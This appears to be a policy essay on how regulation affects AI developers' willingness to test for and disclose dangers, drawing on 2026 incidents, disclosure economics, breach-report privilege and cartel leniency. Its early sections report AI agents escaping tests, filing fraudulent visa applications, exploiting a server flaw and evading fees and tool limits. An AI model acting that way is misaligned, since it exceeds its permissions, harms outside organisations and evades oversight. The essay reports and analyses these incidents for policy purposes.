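The government responded within hours to Anthropic's next large disclosure. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that the company discovered the visa applications in late September, told the State Department about them on Thursday 8 October, and told the Super Intelligence Force on Friday.

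The task force responded the same day with a statement about the "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems". It said it expected Anthropic to be fully open with the affected organisations and the public, and to pay for or provide whatever repair they needed. It also said that reporting and remediation were "not optional" for the whole industry, and that companies had to cooperate with federal and state law enforcement.

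Disclosure caused this action. The task force said that Anthropic's report "underscores precisely why" the president had created the task force, and *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) described the directive as its first "action". Curi and colleagues noted, however, that the statement did not set out penalties. It referred to a memorandum of understanding with the leading developers rather than a statute, and President Trump had called the accord that their chief executives signed in September "morally binding". At the task force's first formal meeting on 15 October, members discussed no new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). They assigned Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, to build a system for developers to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.

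Anthropic described the same events much more mildly. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published late that Friday, the company said the cases it had found had "minimal real-world impact" and were significantly less severe than the July incidents. Besides the form submissions, the report covered models that exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, got around token or fee requirements for data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a web tool. Anthropic didn't name the organisations involved, partly at their request, and gave less detail than it otherwise would have.

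That restraint had little effect. A State Department official told journalists how many applications the model had filed and in which months, and the Philadelphia police spoke publicly about the false murder tip. A developer that reports to a government body has limited control over what the public hears next, and it cannot count on officials to describe the facts as it does. A company would not welcome the word "fraudulent" on the day it comes forward, particularly since fraud normally requires intent to deceive.

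### The FTC's demands

The FTC may have begun investigating OpenAI and Anthropic before they disclosed that their agents had escaped from tests and attacked other companies. The agency confirmed the investigation on 30 September, after the disclosures, which can make it look like punishment for them. *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the agency opened the probe "this summer". *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that it began before an unreleased OpenAI model went rogue. If officials have described the sequence correctly, the July disclosures could not have prompted the investigation.

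The companies' disclosures may still have shaped the FTC's investigation. On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands of more than 50 pages each. Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop*, citing a person familiar with the demands, that the agency asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies. Much of what outsiders knew about those incidents came from the companies. The combination of requests also fits a deception case, in which the agency would compare what a company told its customers with its records.

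Anthropic's visa report, by contrast, probably had little to do with the demands, although they came only five days after it. Officials had already signalled in September that demands would go out in the coming weeks. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), a digest of the television networks' reporting, noted that neither CBS nor ABC had identified which specific conduct the agency was examining. Without that information, nobody outside the agency can say how much of the case depends on voluntary disclosure.

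Curi reported in mid-October that the FTC also planned to compel top executives to testify about their products. Later that month, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that Anthropic's executives and people at other AI companies had received such demands. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. No penalty, lawsuit or closure appears to have followed by early December.

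#### The evaluator's records

CBS News reported that the FTC would also seek information from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities and reviews developers' safety claims. According to Curi, the agency planned to send demands to the developers first and to outside organisations afterwards.

METR doesn't sell a chatbot to consumers, but it sees material that developers don't publish, so it is more useful to the FTC as a witness than as a target. After the July incidents, for example, Anthropic was discussing a review in which METR would read all the transcripts and get some access to the models. Anthropic planned to publish only one of those transcripts at first, lightly redacted, to protect the organisations its models had attacked.

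A demand to METR could therefore cover documents that a developer had voluntarily shared with an evaluator it trusted. These might not give the FTC anything new, since it can ask the developer for its own transcripts, but METR's records would add an independent interpretation, including its staff's notes, their disagreements with the developer, and warnings that the developer received and perhaps ignored. A developer worried about this could easily give outside evaluators less. A small nonprofit evaluator may also find a long demand harder to answer than a company with a large legal department would.

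This part of the investigation could affect dangerous capability findings more than the requests about incidents do, because outside evaluation is one of the few ways such findings reach anyone beyond the company before a model's release.

### State and private lawsuits

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer-protection law on the day the FTC sent its demands. Florida had sued in June. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the states allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They say the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits over alleged harms. The company says it has built strong protections for younger users.

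These cases concern injuries to people who used a product, and Florida sued before the July disclosure, so they are poor evidence that governments punish developers for reporting breakouts. But they do make safety documents riskier to write. A plaintiff who says ChatGPT harmed a child will want to know what OpenAI's tests found about children, and a court can order the company to produce results it never published. In the earlier model, such suits raise both the follow-on cost of a candid finding and the cost of silence if the finding comes out in litigation.

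### A capability finding: weaknesses in cryptography

The incidents above all involve something a model did. The closest to a pure dangerous capability finding is a discovery about cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online communication secret. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography protecting the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

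Anthropic and OpenAI had gone to the government first, reporting the weaknesses "promptly" by their own account, and had consulted officials closely about what to disclose and when. The government announced the problem on 2 December and urged organisations to move to the newer standards faster. Both companies supported that call and moved the planned change in their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027. They withheld their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries, so outsiders cannot check how promptly they reported.

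*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the National Security Agency and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation about unexpectedly fast progress. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal it. The New York Times, as relayed by Digg, reported that the NSA had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic to limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. Nobody is reported to have investigated or sued the companies over what they disclosed.

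It is unclear whether all the developers paused. The joint statement did not announce a pause. In it, the companies defended the testing, arguing that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act and that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. They did restrict access to the findings and strengthen safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop new attacks.

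A request to pause is enforcement after disclosure only if the government backs it with an order or a penalty. Even without either, a developer that expects to lose a research programme over its next finding has a reason to delay reporting it, or to avoid that line of testing. VandeHei also reported that the NSA scrutinises unreleased models more than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. If developers come to believe that reporting a capability can delay a launch, that belief could affect them much more than SB 53's $1 million maximum penalty. VandeHei did not say whether the administration's decisions relied on findings that developers had volunteered, and he thought the government had handled the cryptography problem well.

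The episode shows that developers will report an alarming finding when they have a confidential channel, a recipient able to act on the warning, and an obvious public use for it. That does not mean they will report every dangerous capability. Flaws in cryptography threaten the developers' own systems and their government's secrets, and two companies found them at about the same time, so neither could expect to keep them hidden for long by staying silent. A company that finds its model is unusually good at designing pathogens has fewer of these reasons to report it.

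### Punishing delay or punishing candour

Officials say they object to delays and harm to outsiders. The Super Intelligence Force warned that it would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". The Philadelphia police objected to the delay over the false tip. The AI Office wanted more from OpenAI. If developers believe this account, they should disclose sooner.

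Much of the delay came before the developer knew about the incident. Anthropic took about two months to discover the Philadelphia tip and then a week or two to report it. Criticising the whole delay puts reasonable pressure on the company to monitor its models better, but it also gives companies a reason not to look for old incidents. Anthropic's July review found an April intrusion that nobody else is known to have noticed. A company that expected trouble over a three-month-old break-in might monitor its future tests closely but not review its old transcripts.

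Critics are more concerned about how the disclosed documents are later used. Brinsa (2026), in *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence*, argued that system cards and incident logs start to look like evidence under FTC scrutiny, and cited the July tests, in which Anthropic told its models that they had no internet access when they did. That example is a weak deception case because the false statement was made to models, not consumers. The 2023 demand better supports the broader concern, since the FTC based one of its requests on OpenAI's system card. Hoefer shares the concern but also sees a benefit for defendants. A body of detailed reports would help courts distinguish foreseeable failures from new ones, which would help a developer whose model failed in a new way.

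No developer is known to have paid a fine because it reported an incident or a capability, and none can yet show that reporting earned it leniency. There is also little sign that regulators have rewarded faster disclosure. Within three days of finding all the incidents, Anthropic had notified the organisations its models attacked, while OpenAI took a month to tell the Australian government about the Medicare portal. The FTC sent both companies demands of more than 50 pages. Reports of those demands did not mention Google, which said nothing publicly about Gemini's break-ins until a newspaper asked. The FTC may have contacted Google without anyone reporting it, or may not have known about the break-ins when it decided which companies to send demands to.

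The government has moved toward combining the roles of receiving reports and bringing cases, though separating them would have made its position clearer. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, also helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, and the task force's October statement set no limits on the use of information that companies volunteered. A developer's lawyers have to assume that the FTC may read whatever the developer sends to Michael's new reporting system.

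## How liability for knowledge affects testing and record-keeping

A developer decides whether to test for a dangerous capability, and whether to record the result, before it decides whether to disclose it. If the law treats a developer more harshly for a danger it knew about than for one it missed, the developer can lower its legal risk by staying ignorant. Developers may then fail to discover dangers they could have fixed, and the FTC cannot demand logs of tests that were never run or recorded.

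### When a test stops being worth running

Suppose a safety test costs a developer $1 million and has a one-in-ten chance of finding a danger. A finding is worth $50 million to the developer in harm avoided, but it also brings a legal cost of L. On average, the developer gains 5 from testing and pays 1 + 0.1L, so it tests when

5 > 1 + 0.1L

This holds as long as L is below 40. At L = 30, the test leaves the developer $1 million better off on average. At L = 45, it would leave the developer $0.5 million worse off, so the developer doesn't run it. If the fix would also have spared other people $200 million of harm, skipping the test costs them $20 million on average.

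Liability most easily discourages tests for rare dangers, because the developer pays for every test but benefits only from those that find something. If the chance of a finding is one in 20, the developer stops testing once L reaches 30. If the chance is one in 50, the developer gains nothing from testing even when L is zero, unless the rarer danger is also more costly.

The developer could also run the test without keeping a written record. Suppose engineers who only hear about the result in a meeting fix the problem less thoroughly, so the finding saves $40 million instead of $50 million, but the legal cost falls to $15 million. The unwritten test is then worth $1.5 million on average, more than the written test at L = 30. Legal risk can therefore lead a developer to stop keeping records at a level well below the one that would make it stop testing.

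### How a duty to disclose can reduce testing

A duty to publish results can discourage testing even without fines for bad results, because customers react to bad news. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, modelled firms that can pay to learn how much harm their products will cause. When disclosure is voluntary, a firm can announce a good result and hide a bad one. Compulsory disclosure removes that option, so the test is worth less to the firm and fewer firms pay for one. Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, give the example of a drug company that limits its studies of side effects because it would have to disclose all the findings.

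In the earlier example, developers are spread evenly over five levels of danger, disclosure is voluntary, and outsiders rate a silent developer at about 3.4 on average. A developer that tests can publish a result of 1, 2 or 3 and otherwise stay silent and be rated 3.4, so its average rating is about 2.6. Testing therefore improves its image by more than three quarters of a level. Under compulsory disclosure, outsiders know that a silent developer hasn't tested, so they assume it is average, a 3. A developer that tests must publish every result, and its average rating is also 3, so testing doesn't improve its image on average. Polinsky and Shavell's firms still gain a little from testing here, because they can set better prices once they know the risk.

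Polinsky and Shavell found that either compulsory or voluntary disclosure can be better for the public. Compulsory disclosure gives buyers the bad news, but firms test more when disclosure is voluntary, which produces more good news. For dangerous capabilities, this comparison favours compulsory disclosure, because people defending against a danger need the bad news most. But firms in the model cannot use test results to make their products safer, which is a major purpose of safety testing. An AI developer can retrain its system, add safeguards or delay release. Discouraging a test therefore does more harm to the public than the model implies, but the developer also has a reason to test that the model's firms lack.

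The result assumes that a firm can prove what a test found but cannot prove that it never tested. It also assumes that the government, which can compel testimony, has at least some chance of discovering what a firm knows. Without that chance, firms could ignore the duty and would test as much as before.

Making firms liable for negligence doesn't change the result. In the model, firms take enough care to avoid liability, so buyers still bear the harm and still react to test results. Under strict liability, a firm pays for harm however careful it was. Buyers then expect full compensation and have no reason to care about test results, so a duty to disclose has no effect on testing. This works only if firms can pay for all the harm they cause, and even a large AI developer might be unable to do so after a catastrophe.

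Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite had reached a similar conclusion in *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (1985), though testing is free in their model. If disclosure is voluntary, buyers assume that a silent seller has tested and is hiding the worst result, so sellers have to test and publish. A duty to disclose test results gives sellers an excuse for silence, because buyers then assume that a silent seller hasn't tested. Sellers that would lose more from a bad result than they would gain from a good one therefore prefer not to test. The argument assumes that buyers interpret silence correctly and that the law is strict enough for them to rely on it.

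Less testing isn't always a loss. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, concluded that voluntary disclosure gives people too much incentive to acquire information, and that requiring sellers to disclose is socially desirable. An AI developer would be testing wastefully if it ran a tenth benchmark only to have something flattering to publish. But Bar-Gill and Porat (2017), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, point out that Shavell's result depends on the seller knowing no more than the buyer before investigating. If the seller already knows more, compulsory disclosure no longer produces the ideal outcome. AI developers usually know more, since they chose the training data and tested earlier versions of the model.

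### When a company's own audits count against it

In *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994), Jennifer Arlen showed that making companies pay for their employees' crimes can discourage internal monitoring in much the same way. Monitoring deters some crimes, but it also makes the authorities more likely to learn about the rest.

Suppose employees would commit ten crimes without monitoring and the authorities would detect 10% of them, so the company would expect to pay one fine. If monitoring cuts the crimes to six but raises detection to 30%, the company expects to pay 1.8 fines, and higher fines make monitoring less attractive. The problem disappears if monitoring deters enough crime. If it cut the crimes to three, the company would expect to pay 0.9 fines. Arlen's argument also requires that the company pays the same fine no matter how much it monitored,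 and that the authorities tend to learn what the monitoring finds.

Anthropic's July 2026 review of its old test runs shows how this could apply to AI. The review revealed some past break-ins that the victims hadn't noticed. In the short run, it could only add to the company's legal exposure, but it also helped Anthropic prevent similar incidents.

Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico's *Environmental Self-Auditing* (2000) considers companies that must decide whether to look for violations and whether to fix what they find. Encouraging both is hard. Suppose a violation costs $15 million to fix and regulators have a 50% chance of discovering it. The fine is $20 million if the company didn't know about the violation and $60 million if it knew and did nothing.

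A company that finds a violation will fix it, because leaving it alone would cost $30 million in fines on average. But a company expects to pay only $10 million if it never looks, so it doesn't look. If the regulator cuts the higher fine to $20 million, companies no longer have a reason to avoid looking, but those that find a violation no longer fix it.

Pfaff and Sanchirico propose basing the fine on how hard the company looked for violations. If a company that made no effort had to pay the $60 million fine, ignorance would cost it $30 million on average, and looking for the violation and fixing it would be cheaper. Where the regulator can't judge a company's effort, they suggest relying on more visible signs, such as whether the company reported and corrected the violation.

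### What lawyers kept out of breach reports

The best direct evidence on records comes from cybersecurity, where companies hire outside investigators after a breach and then worry about who will read the report. Some reports are privileged, meaning the company can legally keep them out of court proceedings or away from an opponent. In the United States, privilege covers communications made to get legal advice, and the related work-product doctrine protects documents that a company prepares because it expects a lawsuit.

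A 2020 ruling against the bank Capital One made this protection look unreliable. A 2019 breach had exposed the data of about 100 million people. The bank and its law firm hired the security company Mandiant, which wrote a report on how the breach happened, which defences failed and what to fix. Customers who sued the bank asked for the report. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Capital One Ordered to Produce Forensic Report in Data Breach Class Action*, a magistrate judge ordered the bank to hand it over because it would have taken the same form even if nobody had expected a lawsuit. National Law Review's *District Court Decides Capital One Forensic Report Dispute* reported that a district judge upheld the order on 25 June.

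The court also gave weight to the bank's existing contract with Mandiant and to its decision to share the report with technical staff and managers. Both practices can help prevent another breach, since investigators who already know a network can work faster and engineers have to read the findings to act on them. But they also make the report harder to keep from plaintiffs.

*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) examines how lawyers responded to this risk, using 69 interviews held between 2020 and 2022 with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and others. None of the 23 lawyers interviewed always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half routinely told them not to. One lawyer had obtained written reports in about 75% of cases before the Capital One ruling and in less than 25% afterwards. An investigator estimated that lawyers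 requested a formal report less than 5% of the time, because it would have to "document all the screw ups".

When investigators did write something, lawyers often told them what to leave out:

- **Recommendations.** If an investigator lists nine repairs and the client makes three, a plaintiff can blame the next breach on the other six.
- **Descriptions of weaknesses.** One former investigator spent two or three days arguing with lawyers who didn't want the report to say that a particular server was vulnerable.
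- **Judgements.** One lawyer asked for no adjectives or adverbs, and another tried to keep out references to best practice.

Lawyers also tried to keep early theories about a breach out of writing, since later evidence often contradicts them.

Some lawyers thought oral recommendations were enough, but most investigators disagreed. One pointed out that nobody can read out 7,000 internet addresses for a client to block, and that the person who hears the advice may soon leave. Without a written report, security staff also lack a document they could use to ask their managers for money. Companies with especially poor security were among the least likely to get a full report.

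Fear of liability seems to have had much less effect on whether companies tested their security before a breach. Courts rarely protect routine security audits from disclosure, which could deter companies from commissioning them, but most of the people Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed considered this risk more theoretical than real, because preventing a breach mattered far more than keeping an audit out of court. A few lawyers worried that some clients would test less. Lawyers were more willing to change how results were written up. Some toned down alarming assessments, and one told a security firm to leave a damning report as a draft.

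Most AI capability tests resemble these routine audits, since developers run them before release as part of normal business and could rarely expect privilege to cover them. An investigation into an escaped agent is more like a breach investigation. If AI developers' lawyers behave like breach lawyers, developers will keep testing, but their reports will become blander and their incident accounts will contain fewer recommendations.

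Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that interviews cannot show how common a practice is or prove what caused it. Many of the lawyers handled large numbers of breaches for insurers and followed a standard procedure. Some interviewees suspected that such lawyers exaggerated the importance of privilege to stay in charge of the response. AI developers rely more on their own engineers, who may be better placed to insist on a written analysis.

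### Making ignorance costly

A legal duty to test removes much of the advantage of not knowing. In the testing example, at L = 45 the developer loses $0.5 million on average by testing, so an expected penalty slightly above $0.5 million for skipping the test would make testing the better choice. Polinsky and Shavell note that if a government could regulate testing perfectly, it could require disclosure without reducing testing.

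Regulators don't know enough to do this perfectly, and existing duties are narrow. US rules require bicycle makers to test their brakes for a 150-pound rider but not to test how long the brake cables last. Developers could also meet a vague duty with a weak test. Suppose a weak test costs $0.2 million and finds the danger only 1% of the time. At L = 45, it would cost the developer $0.15 million on average, compared with $0.5 million for the proper test, so a developer that could satisfy the regulator with either would choose the weak one.

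The European Union's AI Act already requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. California's law gives large developers considerable freedom to decide what to test, because it holds them only to frameworks they write themselves.

Liability for what a company should have known applies after harm has happened. Suppose a real danger has a 20% chance of both causing harm and leading a court to blame the developer for not testing. Damages of more than $25 million would then make the test worthwhile again at L = 45. US negligence law already allows this kind of claim, so an AI developer cannot count on ignorance as a defence. However, it is difficult for a plaintiff to prove that a reasonable developer would have run the test, and much harder if all the competitors avoid it than if they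 publish results the plaintiff can cite. Publishing a test's results therefore puts pressure on other developers to run it, and a chilling effect on publication would weaken that pressure.

Rules on preserving records stop companies from destroying evidence but rarely require employees to write candid memos. A US company that reasonably expects a lawsuit must keep relevant documents, and courts can punish it if it doesn't. The FTC's demands give OpenAI and Anthropic a similar reason to keep their documents. California's requirement to keep unredacted copies for five years covers the documents a developer had to publish, not every internal test result.

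Automatic logs are harder to suppress because engineers need them to do their jobs. Schwarcz and colleagues suggest requiring companies to collect raw evidence automatically after serious breaches, while giving investigators' analysis stronger protection from use in court. They wouldn't extend that protection to tests done before a breach, because they found little evidence that fear of disclosure was distorting those tests. For AI, automatic logs could show what an agent did, but not that an engineer had warned about it months earlier. The voluntary federal practices of October 2026 also call for written analysis.

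Developers also have commercial reasons to test. A test of whether a model can break into computers also measures how well it writes and understands code, which customers pay for. Business customers want evidence that an agent won't delete their files, and developers would rather find flaws themselves before release than have others find them afterward. These benefits make many tests worth running despite considerable legal risk.

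A developer has weaker incentives to test whether a model could help a novice make a pathogen. Few customers want that capability, and most of the people a fix would protect have no dealings with the developer. If a finding were worth $20 million to the developer instead of $50 million, the developer would stop testing once L reached 10 instead of 40.

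## Cartel leniency: immunity for the first to confess

For decades, competition authorities have rewarded cartel members that report themselves, often with complete immunity. A cartel is a group of competitors that agree to fix prices, rig bids or divide up customers. Authorities offer leniency because members hide the agreement and customers rarely notice it. In the United States and the European Union, only the first firm to come forward can escape punishment entirely.

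### How a firm gets immunity

Price-fixing is a crime in the United States, and executives can go to prison for it. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Criminal Enforcement* sets out three stages in a leniency application:

1. The firm's lawyers ask for a marker, which holds its place in the queue. They have to name the firm and the industry or product, and report some sign of a criminal violation, but they don't need proof yet. While the firm holds the marker, no other member of the same cartel can get one.
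2. Once the firm has supplied enough information, the department issues a conditional leniency letter. The firm then has to provide evidence and keep cooperating.
3. The final letter normally comes after the investigation and any prosecutions have ended.

To qualify for immunity, a firm must confess as a company, do its best to compensate victims, and improve its compliance programme. It must not have forced others to join the cartel or clearly been its leader. Since April 2022 it must also report promptly after discovering the violation. According to PYMNTS's *Cartels 2022 Halfway There Update* (2022), the earlier policy required firms to stop the illegal conduct promptly but not to report it immediately.

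Timing also affects the firm's staff. If the firm applies before an investigation starts and before anyone else has told the department about the cartel, current directors and employees who cooperate escape prosecution too. After an investigation has begun, a firm can still get leniency if it is the first to qualify and the department doesn't yet have enough evidence to convict it, but the department then decides whether to protect the firm's staff. The executives who decide whether to apply may therefore have a personal reason to hurry. Later firms get no leniency under the policy and have to negotiate a plea or go to trial.

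The European Commission fines companies but cannot imprison anyone. Its *Leniency* page describes a programme that began in 1996 and now follows a notice issued in 2006. The first firm to provide enough evidence for an inspection or a finding of infringement pays no fine. According to Chambers' *Cartels 2025* (2025), the next firm to add significant evidence gets 30% to 50% off its fine, the one after that 20% to 30%, and any others up to 20%. Only firms seeking immunity can get a marker, and the Commission may refuse one. Chambers adds that a firm that coerced others into the cartel can get a reduction but not immunity.

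The reductions for later firms help the Commission gather enough evidence. Most of its cartel investigations start with an immunity application, but the first firm's evidence is rarely enough to support a fine, according to WilmerHale's *Disincentives to Leniency* (2018). In October 2013, for example, Panasonic applied for a marker over a cartel in capacitors, which are used in almost all electronic products (European Court of Justice, 2021). Panasonic paid no fine, and in 2018 the Commission fined eight other producers €254 million.

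Immunity from fines does not stop customers from suing for what the cartel overcharged them.

### Why firms fear their partners

Suppose two firms run a cartel that would earn each of them another $60 million if it survived. Each would be fined $200 million if caught, and the authority has a 10% chance of catching them without a confession. If both stay silent, each expects to gain $40 million, which is the $60 million in earnings minus an expected fine of $20 million. If one confesses, the cartel ends, the confessor pays nothing and its partner pays the full fine. If both confess, each has an even chance of being first, so each expects to pay $100 million. The table gives one firm's expected result in millions of dollars.

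| | Partner stays silent | Partner confesses |
|---|---|---|
| Firm stays silent | +40 | −200 |
| Firm confesses | 0 | −100 |

A firm does better by staying silent if it trusts its partner, but if it expects its partner to confess, it can halve its loss by confessing too. With these numbers, confessing becomes the better choice once the firm thinks its partner is more than about 29% likely to confess. The partner is making the same calculation, so a rumour that one of them has hired antitrust lawyers could be enough to send both to the authority. The marker makes it easier to act on such a rumour because a firm can claim first place before gathering its evidence.

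*Trust, Leniency and Deterrence* (Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues, 2014) reports a laboratory experiment on cartels. When the first firm to report got immunity, distrust among the firms seemed to be the main deterrent, and high fines discouraged cartels even when the authority had no chance of finding them by itself. Without leniency, the authority's own chance of detecting a cartel mattered more.

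Zhou and Gartner, in *Delays in Leniency Application*, examined 16 years of Commission decisions and found that firms often applied for leniency long after their cartel had collapsed. Members of a defunct cartel have no cartel profits left to protect, but they also have less reason to fear that another member will confess first. Some may apply only when an investigation looks likely.

### Does leniency reduce cartels?

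More confessions could mean the authority is catching a larger share of cartels, or that there are more cartels to catch. Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, tried to separate these explanations by tracking discoveries over time. In 1993 the United States made leniency automatic for the first firm to confess before an investigation, opened it to some firms that confessed later, and extended it to cooperating staff. If the reform only improved detection, discoveries should have risen and stayed higher. If it also deterred cartels, discoveries should have risen as existing cartels broke up and then fallen as fewer new ones formed.

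Miller examined all the federal cartel charges brought over 20 years and found that they rose and then fell, as they would if leniency deterred cartels. The evidence is indirect, since undetected cartels can't be observed, and other changes in US enforcement could have contributed. Steffen Brenner's study of the EU's first programme, also published in 2009, found no significant increase in deterrence. That programme did not yet clearly promise the first firm full immunity, which may explain the difference.

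*Short and Long Run Effects of Leniency Programs on Cartel Stability* (Borrell, García and colleagues, 2024) makes a better comparison. It covers 243 cartel cases decided by the Commission and by Spain's competition authority, which introduced a similar programme 12 years after the EU, and it uses cases not yet exposed to leniency as the control group. Soon after a programme began, the cartels that authorities uncovered had lasted about twice as long as those uncovered before it. In the long run, the cartels they uncovered had lasted roughly half as long.

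The initial increase makes sense because leniency causes fragile cartels to collapse before anyone finds them, leaving the durable ones to be discovered. The later fall suggests that leniency also makes new cartels shorter-lived and discourages firms from forming them. Borrell and colleagues could not rule out that leniency helps some undetected cartels survive.

Researchers can see every cartel in a laboratory. In *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust*, Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues (2008) recruited 390 participants in Stockholm and Rome and had them play as pairs of competing firms. Each player set a price between 0 and 12. Players who purely competed would both charge 3, while their joint profit was highest if both charged 9. Players formed a cartel by agreeing to discuss prices, and in most versions of the game each cartel had a 10% chance per round of being detected and fined.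 Some versions also gave immunity to a player who was the only one to report the cartel, and one paid that player the partner's fine as a reward.

| Rules | Chance that a pair without a cartel formed one | Share of pairs in a cartel | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalties | 72% | 96% | 4.9 |
| Fines | 32% | 58% | 5.3 |
| Fines and leniency | 18% | 26% | 4.8 |
| Fines, leniency and rewards | 22% | 23% | 4.0 |

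Leniency more than halved the share of pairs in a cartel compared with fines alone. Under fines alone, players who undercut the agreed price almost never reported the cartel at the same time, because they would have had to pay the fine themselves. With leniency, 70% of players who undercut the price also reported. With rewards, players reported 118 of the 120 cartels in the round they formed.

The results for prices were more disappointing. Fines alone raised the average price, because some players angrily reported partners who cheated, even though they had to pay the full fine too, and the threat of being reported discouraged cheating in other cartels. When Bigoni and colleagues removed the option to report, the average price within cartels fell from 5.0 to 3.6 among the players in Rome. Leniency brought the overall average price back to about its level without any penalties, but no lower,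 because the cartels that survived charged high prices. Only rewards clearly reduced the overall average. The players played for small sums, and their fines did not grow with the life of the cartel as real fines often do, so the direction of these effects is more informative than their size.

### When customers sue

A confession gives customers a much stronger case. According to The In-House Lawyer, cooperating with the Commission is in practice an admission of guilt that may affect later lawsuits.

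In the United States, a cartel member can owe three times the harm that the entire cartel caused. Under the Antitrust Criminal Penalty Enhancement and Reform Act of 2004 (ACPERA), a firm that has leniency and helps the people suing owes only the actual harm from its own sales. If four firms with equal sales overcharge customers by $100 million in total, any of them could ordinarily face a claim for $300 million, but the cooperating firm would owe $25 million. *Criminal Cartel Enforcement* (2011), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, found mixed views about the law's impact. Congress made the law permanent in 2020.

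The first dispute in Europe was over whether plaintiffs could see the confession itself. Pfleiderer, a German company, had bought decorative paper from manufacturers that the German competition authority fined in 2008, and it asked for the leniency documents so that it could sue. In 2011 the European Court of Justice ruled that EU law neither guaranteed nor prohibited access, and that national courts had to weigh each case. The German court refused Pfleiderer's request the following year, but a firm thinking of confessing could no longer be sure that its statement would be kept from plaintiffs.

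The EU's Damages Directive of 2014 settled the point by providing that national courts may never order a party to hand over a leniency statement, although they can order disclosure of emails and other evidence that already existed. This is close to a use restriction, since it protects the confession but not the facts. Under the directive, the immune firm normally has to compensate only its own direct and indirect customers and suppliers, and pays other victims only if they cannot get full compensation from the rest of the cartel. But the directive also made suing easier, for example by presuming that cartels cause harm.

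Plaintiffs in US courts often ask for whatever a company submitted to foreign authorities, and the Commission had already taken precautions against this, according to Winston & Strawn's *Leniency Notice Updated Guidance from the European Commission*. A firm can confess orally at the Commission's offices. Other parties to the case can read the transcript but cannot make mechanical copies, and may use it only in the Commission's proceedings, according to Mondaq's *European Commission Adopts New Leniency Framework*. Lawyers for hacked companies also avoid written reports, which often leaves nobody with a full account, whereas the Commission keeps a complete record and restricts who can use it.

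Lawsuits change the payoffs in the earlier table. If customers could claim $50 million from each firm once the cartel came to light, confessing first would cost $50 million instead of nothing. A firm would then confess only if it thought its partner was more than about 46% likely to confess, compared with 29% before. If the law instead exempted the first firm to confess from damages and made its partner pay both shares, the threshold would fall to about 19%. Damages would then encourage confession, because a firm whose partner confessed first would lose more.

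In a laboratory experiment by Olivia Bodnar and colleagues, *The Effects of Private Damage Claims on Cartel Activity* (2023), damages claims reduced the number of cartels that players formed but made the remaining ones more stable, as critics of private lawsuits had feared. The stabilising effect disappeared when the whistleblower was protected from damages as well as fines.

In *Leniency and Damages* (2020), Paolo Buccirossi, Catarina Marvão and Giancarlo Spagnolo reached a compatible conclusion in theory. They argued that damages conflict with leniency because the immune firm has to pay them, and that damages can strengthen leniency if the other cartel members pay instead. They would also let victims see all the evidence, including leniency statements. A firm that owes little or nothing has less reason to fear confessing, while its partners have more reason to fear that it will. The directive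 does roughly the reverse, since it fully shields leniency statements from disclosure but only partly shields the immune firm from damages.

### The fall in applications

Leniency applications fell by 65% across 51 jurisdictions between 2015 and 2021, and by 58% in members of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries (Lapenta, 2023, *The future of leniency programmes*). The pandemic may have deepened the decline, but the average number of applications had already fallen by 42% by 2019. In Germany, applications dropped from 76 in 2015 to 13 in 2020 (Polley, 2022, *Recent Developments in Cartel Enforcement in Germany*).

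Private lawsuits may be one cause of the fall in leniency applications. Lapenta also considers the risk of criminal penalties, the cost of applying in several countries at once, and unpredictable procedures. Authorities may also have come to depend on confessions and put less effort into finding cartels themselves, which would have made silence safer. Lapenta concludes that no single cause is enough to explain the fall. Fewer applications could also mean fewer cartels, but Lapenta doubts this because some studies suggest that the share of undetected cartels has stayed high.

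Law firms put more weight on lawsuits. Allen & Overy's *General downturn in immunity leniency cases continues* says that the costs and uncertainty of leniency, which increasingly include private claims, have greatly reduced applications. Such firms know companies' concerns at first hand because they advise them on whether to apply, but they also have clients who would like fewer lawsuits. The EU directive alone cannot explain the decline, which was just as steep in the Asia-Pacific region.

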